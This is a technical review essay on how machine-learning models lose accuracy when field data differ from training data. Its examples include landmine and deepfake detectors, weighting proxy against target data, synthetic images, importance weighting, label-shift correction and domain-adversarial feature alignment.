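Researchers cannot safely scatter live landmines to photograph them, so they use inert mines and replicas. In *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin (2026) trained detectors to find the PFM-1, a small plastic mine designed to be scattered over a wide area. The team photographed mines in different parts of Binghamton University's nature preserve to vary the surroundings and light (Binghamton University, 2026).

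On validation images, 78% to 91% of the detectors' alarms were correct (precision), and the detectors found 76% to 88% of the mines (sensitivity). On separately collected images, precision was still 74% to 80%, but sensitivity was only 14% to 24%.

According to Red Sky Alliance's *Detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*, the new images came from other locations and sensors, and included 3D-printed replicas as well as a real inert mine. Because the place, the camera and some of the objects changed together, the test does not show which change mattered most. Older detectors had a similar problem. *Applying deep learning to automate UAV-based detection of scatterable landmines* (2020) reported 99.3% accuracy on a partially withheld test set but 71.5% on a completely withheld one.

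Karwandyar and colleagues propose using their detector for a first survey to find out whether an area is mined. Low sensitivity is less of a problem for this purpose. If an area contained 20 visible mines and the detector had an independent 14% chance of finding each one, it would find at least one 95% of the time. But mines in the same area share ground, vegetation and light, so the detector may miss them all for the same reason. An area without detections would still not be safe to walk through.

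### Deepfakes in circulation

A deepfake detector has to recognise images, video or audio made or altered with AI, and the methods for making them keep changing. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 2024 material from social media and users of a deepfake detection platform. The test set has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUROC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it was at most 0.50 for video (no better than guessing), 0.52 for audio and 0.55 for images.

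The new material differed from older benchmarks in its languages, its websites and the methods used to make the fakes. It may also have included more hard cases, since people are more likely to submit material to a detection platform when they cannot judge it themselves. The comparison does not separate these causes. But detectors did better after further training on the new material, so the old training data probably accounted for part of the loss. Forensic analysts were more accurate than even the retrained detectors, which suggests that many of the fakes contained evidence the detectors missed.

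Commercial detectors also did better than the open-source ones, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none reached 90% accuracy on this test. It also cites a benchmark by Sumsub in which simple changes to file quality caused most open-source detectors to fail. Poor file quality can therefore make a detector fail even without a new method of making fakes.

### Do large pretrained models close the gap?

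Pretraining on a large and varied collection might reduce the loss, as with movement data, but many of the image networks that lost accuracy in the field had already been pretrained. Polder and colleagues started with a network trained on COCO, a public image collection of everyday objects, and Chen and colleagues used pretrained networks for all their plankton classifiers.

In the 2019 cell experiment, Lu and colleagues compared features from a network pretrained on ImageNet with those from a network trained only on the cell images. The network trained on cells had the lowest error on the two hardest test sets. Pretraining methods have changed greatly since then, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

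Chen and colleagues got their best plankton results with BEiT, a larger pretrained network. They combined several BEiT networks, altered the training images to imitate changes in the field, and averaged predictions over rotated copies of each test image. This method was 83% accurate on the ten test days, 6 points better than MobileNet. Pretraining may have contributed to the improvement, but so may the other changes.

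A more recent test gives stronger evidence that some modern detectors lose much less accuracy than others when conditions change. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) compared 35 detectors trained on images of imitation landmines in Italy. They tested each detector on held-back Italian images and on images from the United States, which differed in terrain, camera angle, distance, and the size and colour of the targets.

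The main measure was mean average precision, which summarises precision across different levels of sensitivity and then averages over the types of mine. A detection counted as correct if the predicted and true boxes shared at least half of the total area they covered. Every detector scored lower on the American images. The average for five sizes of YOLOv8, a widely used family of fast detectors, fell from 87.5% to 42.9%. RF-DETR-Large, which builds on the pretrained network DINOv2, fell only from 88.0% to 79.9%.

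RF-DETR may have lost less accuracy than YOLOv8 because it uses DINOv2, which learned general visual features from a very large collection of unlabelled images. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of this pretraining, because the two models also differ in architecture, image size and training procedure. Faster R-CNN, an older design without DINOv2, also retained much of its accuracy. Model size alone does not explain the differences either, since larger versions within the same family did not consistently lose less.

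Adding a general image collection to the training data is another way to increase variety. Karwandyar and colleagues trained one detector on mine images alone and another on mine images and COCO images, but accounts of the results conflict. Rock-Torcivia reports that on new images the COCO version had a sensitivity of 14%, compared with 24% for the version trained on mines alone. Red Sky Alliance describes the COCO version as modestly better.

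Lekhak and colleagues also found that annotation errors had distorted earlier results. In the original version of their dataset, the labels for the two types of mine were swapped in the American images, so a detector that correctly identified a mine received no credit for it. With these labels, YOLOv8 averaged 69.4% on Italian images and 10.1% on American ones. Correcting the labels, without retraining the detectors, raised the American score to 35.0% and reduced the apparent loss from 59 points to 34.

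The labels on the Italian images also had errors, including unlabeled mines and badly placed boxes. Correcting them and retraining raised the Italian score more than the American one, so the loss grew again to about 45 points. Poor labels can therefore make a field loss look larger or smaller than it is.

RF-DETR-Large had the highest sensitivity of the 35 detectors on the American images, but it found only 67.5% of the imitation mines at a threshold that Lekhak and colleagues had chosen using Italian images.

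## How much is proxy data worth beside target data?

When a model loses accuracy in the field, developers often collect some target data, as Polder and colleagues did for their crop cameras. They must then decide how much weight to still give the proxy data. More data of either kind reduces variance, but more proxy data does not reduce bias, the systematic error caused by the difference between the two populations.

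### Variance and bias in the simplest case

Jain and colleagues begin with estimating averages, which is simpler than training a classifier but involves the same trade-off. Suppose each example consists of d independent measurements, each with a variance of 1, and a developer wants to estimate each measurement's average in the target population. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the estimates and the true averages, averaged over all the samples the developer might have drawn.

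With n target examples, each estimated average has variance 1/n, so the total error across the d averages is d/n. With m proxy examples, the total variance is d/m, but the estimates centre on the proxy population's averages instead of the target's. Let the squared gap, g, be the sum of the squared differences between the two populations' true averages. The error from proxy data alone is then g + d/m.

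The developer can also combine the two estimates, giving the proxy estimate a weight of α and the target estimate a weight of 1 − α. The bias is then α times the gap. Squaring it and adding the two variances gives

error = α²g + α²d/m + (1 − α)²d/n

This is smallest when

α = (d/n) / (g + d/m + d/n)

Pooling all the examples and treating them equally amounts to choosing α = m/(n + m). For an invented case with 10 measurements, 50 target examples and 1,000 proxy examples, the errors are:

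| Method | Squared gap of 0.1 | Squared gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target data alone | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Proxy data alone | 0.110 | 1.010 |
| All examples pooled equally | 0.100 | 0.917 |
| Best weight | 0.071 (α = 0.65) | 0.167 (α = 0.17) |

Equal pooling gives the proxy data a weight of 95% because there are 20 times as many proxy examples. This does little harm when the gap is small, but when the squared gap is 1, the error is more than four times as large as with the target data alone. At that gap, equal pooling beats using only the target data only if the developer adds no more than 12 proxy examples.

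### The exchange rate

At the best weight, the combined error is the same as the error from n + k target examples, where

k = d / (g + d/m)

The m proxy examples are therefore worth k target examples. With a squared gap of 0.1, 10 proxy examples are worth about 9 target examples, 100 are worth 50, and 1,000 are worth about 91. No amount of proxy data is worth more than d/g target examples, which is 100 for this gap and 10 for a squared gap of 1.

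This limit does not depend on how much target data the developer has, so proxy data matter less as the target set grows. An extra 91 examples almost triple a target set of 50 but add only 9% to a set of 1,000. McKenzie and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added deployment examples to their probes' training data.

Under the formula, the best weight can at most halve the smaller of the two separate errors, and it does so only when they are equal. This is because the reciprocal of the combined error is the sum of the reciprocals of the separate errors.

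### Why the best weight never hurts in this model

In this model, a small enough weight α on the proxy data always lowers the error, however large the gap. Raising α slightly above zero reduces the variance of the target estimate in proportion to α, while the squared bias grows only with α². With a squared gap of 1, any weight between 0 and 0.33 gives a lower error than target data alone, and larger weights give a higher error.

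Jain and colleagues connect this result to Stein's paradox. When a statistician estimates three or more averages from normally distributed data, moving the sample averages towards an arbitrary point by a carefully chosen amount lowers the expected total error. Here the proxy data supply the point, so even unrelated data can help.

The gain from unrelated data is small. If the squared gap were 100, the best weight would be 0.002 and the error would fall from 0.2000 to 0.1996. Shrinking the coefficients towards an arbitrary point such as zero, a standard technique that needs no proxy data, may work just as well. In one simulation, Jain and colleagues set the true coefficients of the proxy and target models at right angles to each other, and the proxy data still reduced the error. But both sets of coefficients had a length of 1, so the squared gap between them was 2, while the squared distance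 from the target coefficients to zero was only 1. Shrinking towards zero might therefore have helped at least as much.

The guarantee also depends on choosing the weight well, but the formula for the best weight includes g, which the developer does not know. With at least three measurements, the developer can calculate a safe weight from the data. The squared distance between the proxy and target sample averages is, in expectation, g + d/m + d/n, which is the denominator of the formula. The James–Stein estimator therefore sets the weight to (d − 2)/n divided by the observed squared distance. If that distance is 0.31 in the invented case, the weight is 0.52, below the best value of 0.65. Averaged over possible samples, this rule does better than target data alone, whatever the size of the gap.

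For classifiers, Jain and colleagues instead try several weights and choose the one with the lowest error on held-back target examples. This uses up target data, and if the validation set is small, a poor weight can easily have the lowest error by chance. Their experiment on film reviews used 10,000 target reviews for validation, far more than most developers who need proxy data will have.

The guarantee covers only the total error. Suppose the squared gap of 1 comes entirely from one of the ten measurements. At the best weight, the error for that measurement rises from 0.020 to 0.041, while the error for each of the others falls from 0.020 to 0.014. A classifier trained on weighted data could similarly improve overall but get worse on the cases where the two populations differ most.

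### A scaling law for mixed data

Jain and colleagues propose a formula of the same kind for trained models. Let the excess error be the amount by which a model's error on target data exceeds the lowest error that any model could reach. Write T(n) for the excess error after training on n target examples alone, S(m) for the excess error after training on m proxy examples alone, and S∞ for the value that S(m) approaches with unlimited proxy data. Then

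excess error ≈ α²S∞ + [α²(S(m) − S∞)^(1/β) + (1 − α)²T(n)^(1/β)]^β

The exponent β describes how quickly the error falls as data are added. If β is 0.5, for example, four times as much target data halves T(n). If β is 1, the formula becomes the one for averages.

To use it, a developer trains models on target samples of several sizes and fits a curve to the models' errors, then does the same with proxy samples, again measuring error on target data. The two curves give T(n), S(m), S∞ and β. The developer can then calculate the best weight for any amount of proxy data, and the expected error, before paying for the data.

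Suppose the lowest possible error rate is 10% and β is 0.5. Suppose also that the available target data alone give an error rate of 14%, the available proxy data alone give 16%, and unlimited proxy data alone would give 15%. The excess errors, in percentage points, are then T(n) = 4, S(m) = 6 and S∞ = 5. The best weight is about 0.38, which gives an excess error of 3.23 points, or an error rate of 13.2%. Unlimited proxy data would lower the excess only to 3.20 points, so there is little reason to collect more. The available proxy data are worth about as much as 53% more target examples, which is how many it would take to reach 13.2% with target data alone.

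The formula is an approximation. It assumes the same β applies to both kinds of data and that unlimited target data would bring the model down to the lowest possible error. Jain and colleagues often found somewhat different exponents for the two sources, and used the one for target data. Fitting that curve also takes enough target examples to train models at several sizes, and the developer is short of target examples.

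### Reviews, cancer survival and small images

Jain and colleagues tested the formula by training models on many mixtures of target and proxy data. They used measured errors for the single-source models, so the experiments mainly tested the formula's description of the effect of the weight, which was generally correct.

In the first task, a model classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The proxy data were film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads. With a good weight, training on both IMDB and proxy reviews consistently gave a lower error than training on either alone, and the error kept falling with more proxy reviews. Without weights, adding proxy reviews sometimes raised the error.

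The fitted curves show that Goodreads book reviews were a better proxy for IMDB movie reviews than Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews were, despite the difference in subject. For a logistic regression, the lowest achievable error on IMDB reviews was about 10%. Training only on unlimited Goodreads reviews would have led to an error of about 20%, compared with about 25% for unlimited Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The Goodreads data included only reviews with the highest and lowest ratings, which may have made their sentiment clearer.

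The second task used the activity of 500 genes to predict how soon a patient's cancer would progress. Women were the target population and men the proxy. There were about 3,600 patients of each sex, but only half of the women were available for training. The error was the share of patient pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order. According to the fitted values, unlimited data from men alone would give an error of 0.58, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The extrapolation is therefore unreliable for this task, even if the formula describes the measured mixtures well.

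For images, the target data was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and the proxy data was CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with those ten. Every proxy image needed one of the ten target labels, so the researchers used the predictions of a network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The proxy labels therefore contained information from those 10,000 images, and the experiment overstates the value of unrelated images when the mixture had fewer than 10,000 target images. Even with unlimited proxy images labeled this way, the error would have been about 20%.

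### Correcting a proxy model with target data

Weighting treats the difference between the populations as if it affected every measurement equally. If the whole gap came from one of ten measurements, a developer who knew which one could estimate it from the 50 target examples and the other nine from the 1,000 proxy examples. The error would be 0.020 + 9 × 0.001 = 0.029, compared with 0.167 at the best weight.

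Bastani developed a method that looks for such differences automatically. It applies to models that multiply each of d features by a coefficient and add up the results. The method assumes that the difference between the proxy and target coefficients is sparse, meaning only a small number s of them differ. The others can have any value, as long as they are the same in both populations.

The developer first fits a model to the proxy data, which gives a coefficient b̂ⱼ for each feature j. The developer then uses the target data to find the coefficients b that minimise

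(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·b)² + c Σⱼ |bⱼ − b̂ⱼ|

The first sum measures how badly the model fits the target examples, and the second penalises every departure from the proxy model. A large c keeps the proxy model, and a c of zero fits the target data alone. Because the penalty uses absolute values instead of squares, most coefficients keep exactly their proxy values, and only those with clear evidence for a change in the target data move. The second step needs only the proxy model's coefficients, not its training data, so hospitals can use the method without exchanging patient records.

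Bastani compared how many target examples different methods need to reach a given accuracy, measured by the total absolute error in the coefficients. When the proxy model alone isn't accurate enough, training on target data alone takes a number of examples proportional to d², where d is the number of coefficients. Averaging the two models or weighting the two datasets reduces this number by at most a constant factor. With enough proxy data, the two-step method needs a number proportional to s², times a factor that grows slowly with d, where s is the number of coefficients that differ between the two models. If 5 of 100 coefficients differ, s² is 400 times smaller than d², although the extra factor and the constants reduce the advantage.

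The two-step method's advantage depends on the sparsity assumption. Bastani ran a simulation with 100 features, 1,000 proxy examples and 150 target examples. When about a tenth of the coefficients differed between proxy and target, the method came close to a benchmark given the true differences. When all the coefficients differed, it was only slightly better than weighting and well short of the benchmark.

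In the study of diabetes risk, Bastani had records of 980 proxy patients from larger providers and 301 patients from the target provider, with about 100 features for each patient. The two-step method had the highest AUROC of the methods compared. The coefficients it often changed included those for recorded diagnoses of prediabetes, which 4.6% of the proxy patients and 0.6% of the target patients had, and obesity, which 5.6% and 0.9% had. The target percentages amount to only two or three patients each, so the reasons for the changes, though plausible, rest on very few people.

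The method also did well when only the labels were substitutes. On samples of 10,000 hotel listings from Expedia, it used clicks to help predict bookings. It closed half of the gap between weighting and a model trained on the full set of more than two million listings, and in about 70% of trials it identified price as a source of the difference between clicks and bookings.

Sparsity is easier to justify for named features, such as price or a diagnosis, than for the weights inside a neural network, where a small change in the inputs may require small changes to many weights. Fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on target data, also starts from the proxy model, but it can change many weights unless the developer adds a penalty of this kind.

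### Proxy data when the best classifier is the same

In the model of averages, the value of proxy data has a limit because the best estimate differs between the two populations. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) mostly studies the case where one classifier is best for both. Enough proxy data can then match any number of target examples, but each additional target example may take more and more proxy examples to match.

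The transfer exponent, ρ, describes the relation between the proxy and target populations. If a classifier's error on proxy data is ε above the lowest possible in its set of classifiers, its error on target data is at most about ε^(1/ρ) above the lowest possible. When ρ is 1, a classifier that is nearly the best on proxy data is also nearly the best on target data, but when ρ is larger, small flaws on proxy data can be serious on target data. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) summarises the consequence as an effective sample size. Leaving out constants, m proxy examples are worth m^(1/ρ) target examples, so 10,000 proxy examples are worth 10,000 target examples if ρ is 1, but only 100 if ρ is 2.

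A fall detector with a single acceleration threshold shows where ρ comes from. Suppose the target recordings are spread evenly around the correct threshold, but the volunteers who made the proxy recordings produced mostly clear cases, so the density of proxy recordings is proportional to the distance from the threshold. Then ρ is 2, and 10,000 proxy recordings locate the threshold only about as precisely as 100 target recordings would.

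A proxy recording is worth more than a target recording, and ρ is below 1, if the proxy recordings cluster around the threshold. Proxy data can also be worth more when their labels are more reliable, as labels from a controlled laboratory may be.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that if ρ is all we know about how the populations are related, no method can guarantee a much lower error than the better of two simple options, training on the proxy data alone or training on the target data alone. This agrees with the result for averages, where the best weight could at most halve the error. It is hard to know which option is better, because comparing the two models on held-back target examples is unreliable when there are few of them. With 100 examples and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a real difference of 2 points could easily go undetected.

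Hanneke and Kpotufe propose a safer rule, in which a developer keeps every classifier whose error on the target data is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest, then chooses the one with the lowest error on the proxy data. They also show how to limit costs when both kinds of data must be bought. The developer buys a batch of each, doubles the spending every round, and stops as soon as either dataset is sufficient by itself. The total cost is then close to that of the cheaper source, even if the developer didn't know beforehand which source that was. This procedure also needs unlabelled target data. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their methods as theoretical.

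Combining proxy and target data is sometimes much better than using either alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, give the example of a shortcut such as background colour. Suppose two rules for recognising a plant disease are equally accurate on the proxy images, one based on the leaf and the other on the background. Proxy data alone cannot show which is right. A few dozen target images may be too few to train an accurate leaf classifier but enough to reject the background rule, and the proxy images can then be used to refine the leaf rule.

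They also prove that such large gains are impossible in a broad group of problems that includes ordinary linear regression. Bastani's method achieves large gains in linear regression only because it also assumes that few coefficients differ. Their analysis does not cover this kind of structure, since it compares only the errors on the two populations.

### Generated images as training data

Image generators can produce unlimited proxy data at low cost. A common way to judge the images is to train one classifier on them and another on real images, using the same procedure, and compare the two. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) does this with 100 classes from ImageNet. The comparison tests whether generated images can replace real ones, but a developer who already has some real images also needs to know how much the generated ones add.

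Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, estimated an exchange rate. They trained classifiers on part of CIFAR-10, added either real or generated images, and fitted curves to the accuracies. Some generated images came from a generator trained only on the same real images as the classifier. Others came from Stable Diffusion, a general generator trained on a huge collection of pictures from the internet. Their fitted formulas give these equivalents:

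| Real images at the start | Real images added | Equivalent from a generator trained on the starting images | Equivalent from Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,700 | 16,100 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 23,800 | 63,300 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | 20,200 | 627,000 |

The first two rows show diminishing returns. Matching twice as many additional real images takes about four times as many generated ones. The last row shows that the fits are unreliable for larger datasets. It equates 20,200 generated images with 25,000 real ones, although Wang and colleagues state that the same improvement always takes more generated images than real ones. The figures are best read as rough estimates for small datasets.

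A generator trained on the classifier's own images can improve the classifier, even though the generator has no additional information about the target population. One explanation is that it produces plausible variations of the real images, which make it harder for the classifier to memorise individual examples. On a set of blood cell images, adding four generated images for every real one in the full training set raised accuracy from 97.83% to 98.56%, removing about a third of the errors. A general-purpose generator could not replace the trained one in this case. When Wang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3 for particular types of blood cell, the pictures looked very different from real ones.

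Generated images also remain easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues trained a network to tell real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones, and it was right more than 98% of the time. If a developer used generated images for only some classes, a model could learn to use signs that an image was generated as a shortcut for predicting its class.

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, studied how many generated images to add when their influence grows with their number, as in ordinary pooling. Their theory predicts that test error falls at first as the share of generated data rises, then increases as the difference from real data begins to dominate. They report confirming this on CIFAR-10 and on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. Jain and colleagues found no such upper limit on how many examples to add because they chose the examples' weight separately from their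 number.

In the simplified model that Shidani and colleagues analyse, doubling the number of real examples raises the best number of generated ones by only about 70%, so generated data should make up a smaller share of a larger dataset. If the generated data matched the real population exactly, there would be no upper limit on how much to add.

Other experiments found that real images contribute more than synthetic ones. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), adding real images to a synthetic training set gave a significant benefit, while adding synthetic images to a real one gave large models only minor benefits. *Beyond Objects* (2025) varied the number of real images in a task of telling similar types of aircraft apart. With 100 generated images per class, accuracy rose from 25.2% with one real image per class to 80.5% with 16. The researchers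 trained both the generator and the classifier on the real images. The choice of generation method also mattered less when there were more real images. The paper's own method beat an earlier one, DataDream, by 6.9 points with one real image per class but by only 1.6 points with 16.

Another way to measure the value of generated images is to replace real ones with them and see when accuracy falls. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) did this for a network that grades embryos a few days after fertilisation. The researchers tried three generator settings for each of two grades, one for the inner cells and one for the outer layer. With 40% of the real images replaced, accuracy had still not fallen by a statistically significant amount for two of the three inner-cell settings and one of the three outer-layer settings. This does not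 prove that the generated images were equivalent to real ones, because a comparison based on five training runs per condition could have missed a small difference.

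## Can accuracy be restored without labelled target data?

Developers often have many target inputs but no labels for them. A hospital stores every X-ray it takes, but somebody has to decide what each one shows. Several methods try to correct a proxy-trained classifier using only unlabelled target inputs, or only general knowledge of how the target differs. Each method assumes that something stays the same between the proxy and target populations, and developers can't tell from the inputs alone which assumption is right.

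Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate this with a pneumonia predictor whose only feature is whether a patient coughs. For an invented version with numbers, suppose that 10% of proxy patients have pneumonia, and that 80% of those with pneumonia and 20% of the others cough. In total, 26% of proxy patients cough. If 50% of target patients cough, at least three explanations fit:

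| Explanation | Kind of shift | Pneumonia among patients who cough | Pneumonia overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy population, for comparison | None | 31% | 10% |
| People with a cough visit this clinic more often | Covariate | 31% | 17% |
| There is an outbreak of pneumonia | Prevalence | 80% | 50% |
| A cold is spreading among people without pneumonia | Concept | 16% | 10% |

Importance weighting gives the right answer for the first explanation and prevalence correction for the outbreak. Neither works for the cold.

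### Weighting the proxy examples

Importance weighting is the standard remedy for covariate shift. Each proxy example gets the weight w(x) = q(x) / p(x), the ratio of target density to proxy density at that input. With r(x) again the probability of an error on input x,

Σ p(x) w(x) r(x) = Σ q(x) r(x)

because p(x) cancels. The weighted error on proxy data therefore estimates the target error, and a model that minimises one also minimises the other.

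Suppose 900 of 1,000 proxy recordings for a fall detector come from young adults and 100 from older adults, while older adults make up 80% of the target population. Each recording from a young adult gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22, and each recording from an older adult gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If the detector is wrong on 5% of recordings from young adults and 20% of those from older adults, its unweighted error is 6.5% and its weighted error is 17%, which equals its error on the target population.

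Reweighting increases variance. By the effective sample size formula used earlier for confounded sources, the 1,000 weighted recordings give about as much precision as 155 equally weighted ones. The standard error of the measured error rate rises from 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. If only 10 of the 1,000 recordings came from older adults, each would have a weight of 80 and the effective sample size would be about 16. If none did, there would be no recordings from that group to reweight. This is why reweighting helped Cai and colleagues when young people were overrepresented in their census data but could not replace the missing older people.

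For images or sensor recordings, developers have to estimate the weights. One way is to train a second classifier to tell target inputs from proxy inputs. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability s of coming from the target, the estimated weight is s / (1 − s), or 4 when s is 0.8. Lipton and colleagues object that these weights are not guaranteed to be correct. Kernel mean matching instead chooses weights that make the two sets of inputs similar on average, but Lipton's team could not run it on more than about 8,000 examples. Weighting also fails when a network can tell the populations apart almost perfectly, as often happens with images, because nearly all the proxy examples then get weights close to zero and a few get enormous ones.

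### Why weighting has little effect on large networks

Weighting the training examples matters most when a model cannot fit them all. A straight line fitted to a curve has to miss some points, and the weights determine which. A large network can classify every training example correctly, so there is no such trade-off.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect on that number. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton combined nine networks by majority vote. On average, 82% of the 17 resulting models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of single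 networks that differed only in their random starting point. The voting probably raised the first figure, but the weights had clearly made little difference.

The usual training loss explains why. For an example that the network classifies correctly, the loss is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the score falls on the correct side. A weight of 256, about e^5.5, changes the loss to e^(−(m − 5.5)), as if the margin were 5.5 smaller. Once every example is on the correct side, the network can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores, so the margins grow without limit and a fixed change of 5.5 becomes negligible. For linear classifiers on separable data, the boundary approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes, which depends only on where the nearest examples lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends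 this kind of analysis to deep networks.

Anything that stops the scores from growing can preserve some of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, both did this. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. But the weights' effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the target population. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes later methods that learn the weights during training instead of calculating them from densities.

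Stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Under the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, but developers usually stop after three or four. Discarding examples from one class changed the predictions even after long training. For the fall detector, discarding recordings would leave 100 from older adults and 25 from young ones.

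Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class, not by how common each input was, so their experiments do not directly test a correction for covariate shift. But the argument about margins applies to both kinds of weight.

### Estimating prevalence from the flagged rate

Under prevalence shift, sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations, so the share of target cases that a classifier flags, f, depends only on the unknown prevalence, π:

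f = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives

π = [f − (1 − specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The hypothetical classifier from the earlier sections flags 21.5% of target cases, so the estimated prevalence is (0.215 − 0.20) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 2%. This recovers the true prevalence without target labels, even though the share of flagged cases is more than ten times as high.

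A developer can use the estimate to correct the classifier's scores by dividing the odds by 49, as before. A case is then more likely to be positive than negative only if its proxy score is above 98%, and raising the threshold to 98% would restore much of the lost accuracy.

The correction also works with several classes. Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman, in *Extended Methods to Handle Classification Biases*, give the example of ecologists who count animals with an image classifier. If the classifier often mistakes species X for species Y, an increase in X will look like an increase in Y. Suppose a classifier for three species makes these errors on proxy data:

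| Label assigned | True species A | True species B | True species C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 10% | 90% |

If it labels 10% of the target images as A, 25% as B and 65% as C, the true shares a, b and c satisfy

0.10 = 0.8a + 0.1b

0.25 = 0.2a + 0.8b + 0.1c

0.65 = 0.1b + 0.9c

The solution is 10% A, 20% B and 70% C. This kind of table is called a confusion matrix, and solving the equations amounts to inverting it.

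Lipton and colleagues show that the classifier used for this can be biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix can be inverted and the proxy data contain every target class. If the classifier gave two species the same mixture of labels, the equations could not separate them, and the developer would have to merge them into one class. A more accurate classifier gives more precise estimates. When developers can choose how many examples of each class to label, Lipton and colleagues advise collecting equal numbers, because the developers can correct for the target's proportions later.

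The full method splits the proxy data in half, using one half to train a classifier and the other to estimate its confusion matrix. The developer estimates the ratio of target to proxy prevalence for each class, sets any negative ratios to zero, and retrains with the ratios as weights. This improved accuracy on handwritten digits and small photographs, but the researchers had created the shifts by changing only the class proportions, so the method's assumption held exactly.

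The retraining step may also lose its effect if it runs too long. Byrd and Lipton note that the earlier experiment trained networks for 10 passes over the photographs, while some networks take up to 200 to converge. Correcting the scores after training avoids this problem, but the scores must be reliable as probabilities.

### When prevalence correction makes things worse

Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman warn that in small samples the correction can add more error than it removes. The formula subtracts one uncertain rate from another and divides by a number below one, which magnifies the sampling error. If the developer measured the invented classifier on 500 positives and 500 negatives and applied it to 1,000 target cases, the estimated prevalence would have a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points and would fall below zero about a quarter of the time. With two classes, the usual remedy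 is to replace a negative estimate with zero.

Even an error of that size is much smaller than the original error of 19.5 points, so the correction is worthwhile here. But if 80% of the target were positive, the same classifier would flag 80% of it, because the misses and false alarms would cancel. The correction could then only add sampling error. Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman describe a compromise from earlier work that averages the corrected and uncorrected estimates.

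A simpler correction multiplies the number of cases given each label by the share of such cases that were labelled correctly or incorrectly in the test set. It has less sampling error, but those shares depend on prevalence. For the invented classifier, the correction would count 82.6% of flagged target cases as positive, when only 8.8% are.

The correction is also sensitive to changes within a class. If the invented classifier's specificity in the target were 79% instead of 80%, a flagged rate of 21.5% would mean a prevalence of about 0.7%, but the formula would still give 2%. In simulations by Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman, the average scores of the two classes were 0.2 apart, and moving them by only 0.05 caused substantial errors. A change in case mix can also cause such errors, so an estimate from clear proxy cases may be badly wrong for a population with many borderline ones.

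### Making proxy and target features indistinguishable

Feature alignment tries to remove the differences between the proxy and target populations from the network's internal features. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced DANN, the method that failed on satellite images in the study by Cai and colleagues. DANN has three parts: a feature extractor that turns each input into a list of numbers, a label predictor that uses those numbers to classify the input, and a domain classifier that uses them to predict whether the input came from the proxy or the target.

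At each training step, the label predictor learns from labelled proxy examples, while the domain classifier learns to tell proxy inputs from target inputs, which requires no class labels. DANN adjusts the feature extractor to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier. It does the latter by reversing the sign of the domain classifier's correction before passing it back to the feature extractor. If training succeeds, the features still predict the proxy labels but no longer show whether an input came from the proxy or the target data.

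*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) writes the general aim as minimising

proxy error + α × distance between proxy and target features

where α sets how much alignment matters. The first two terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound motivate this. But alignment can increase the remaining term, λ (the lowest combined error of any single classifier), without the developer noticing.

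*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which aligning the proxy and target inputs destroys accuracy on the target. Proxy inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies every input in both populations correctly. Adding 1 to every proxy input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the two populations, so that both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the proxy positives are now above ½ and the target positives below it, so any classifier with perfect accuracy on the proxy has a 100% error rate on the target.

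Subtracting each target input from 2 would also have aligned the populations perfectly, and this time target positives would have matched source positives. The unlabelled data provide no basis for choosing between the two alignments.

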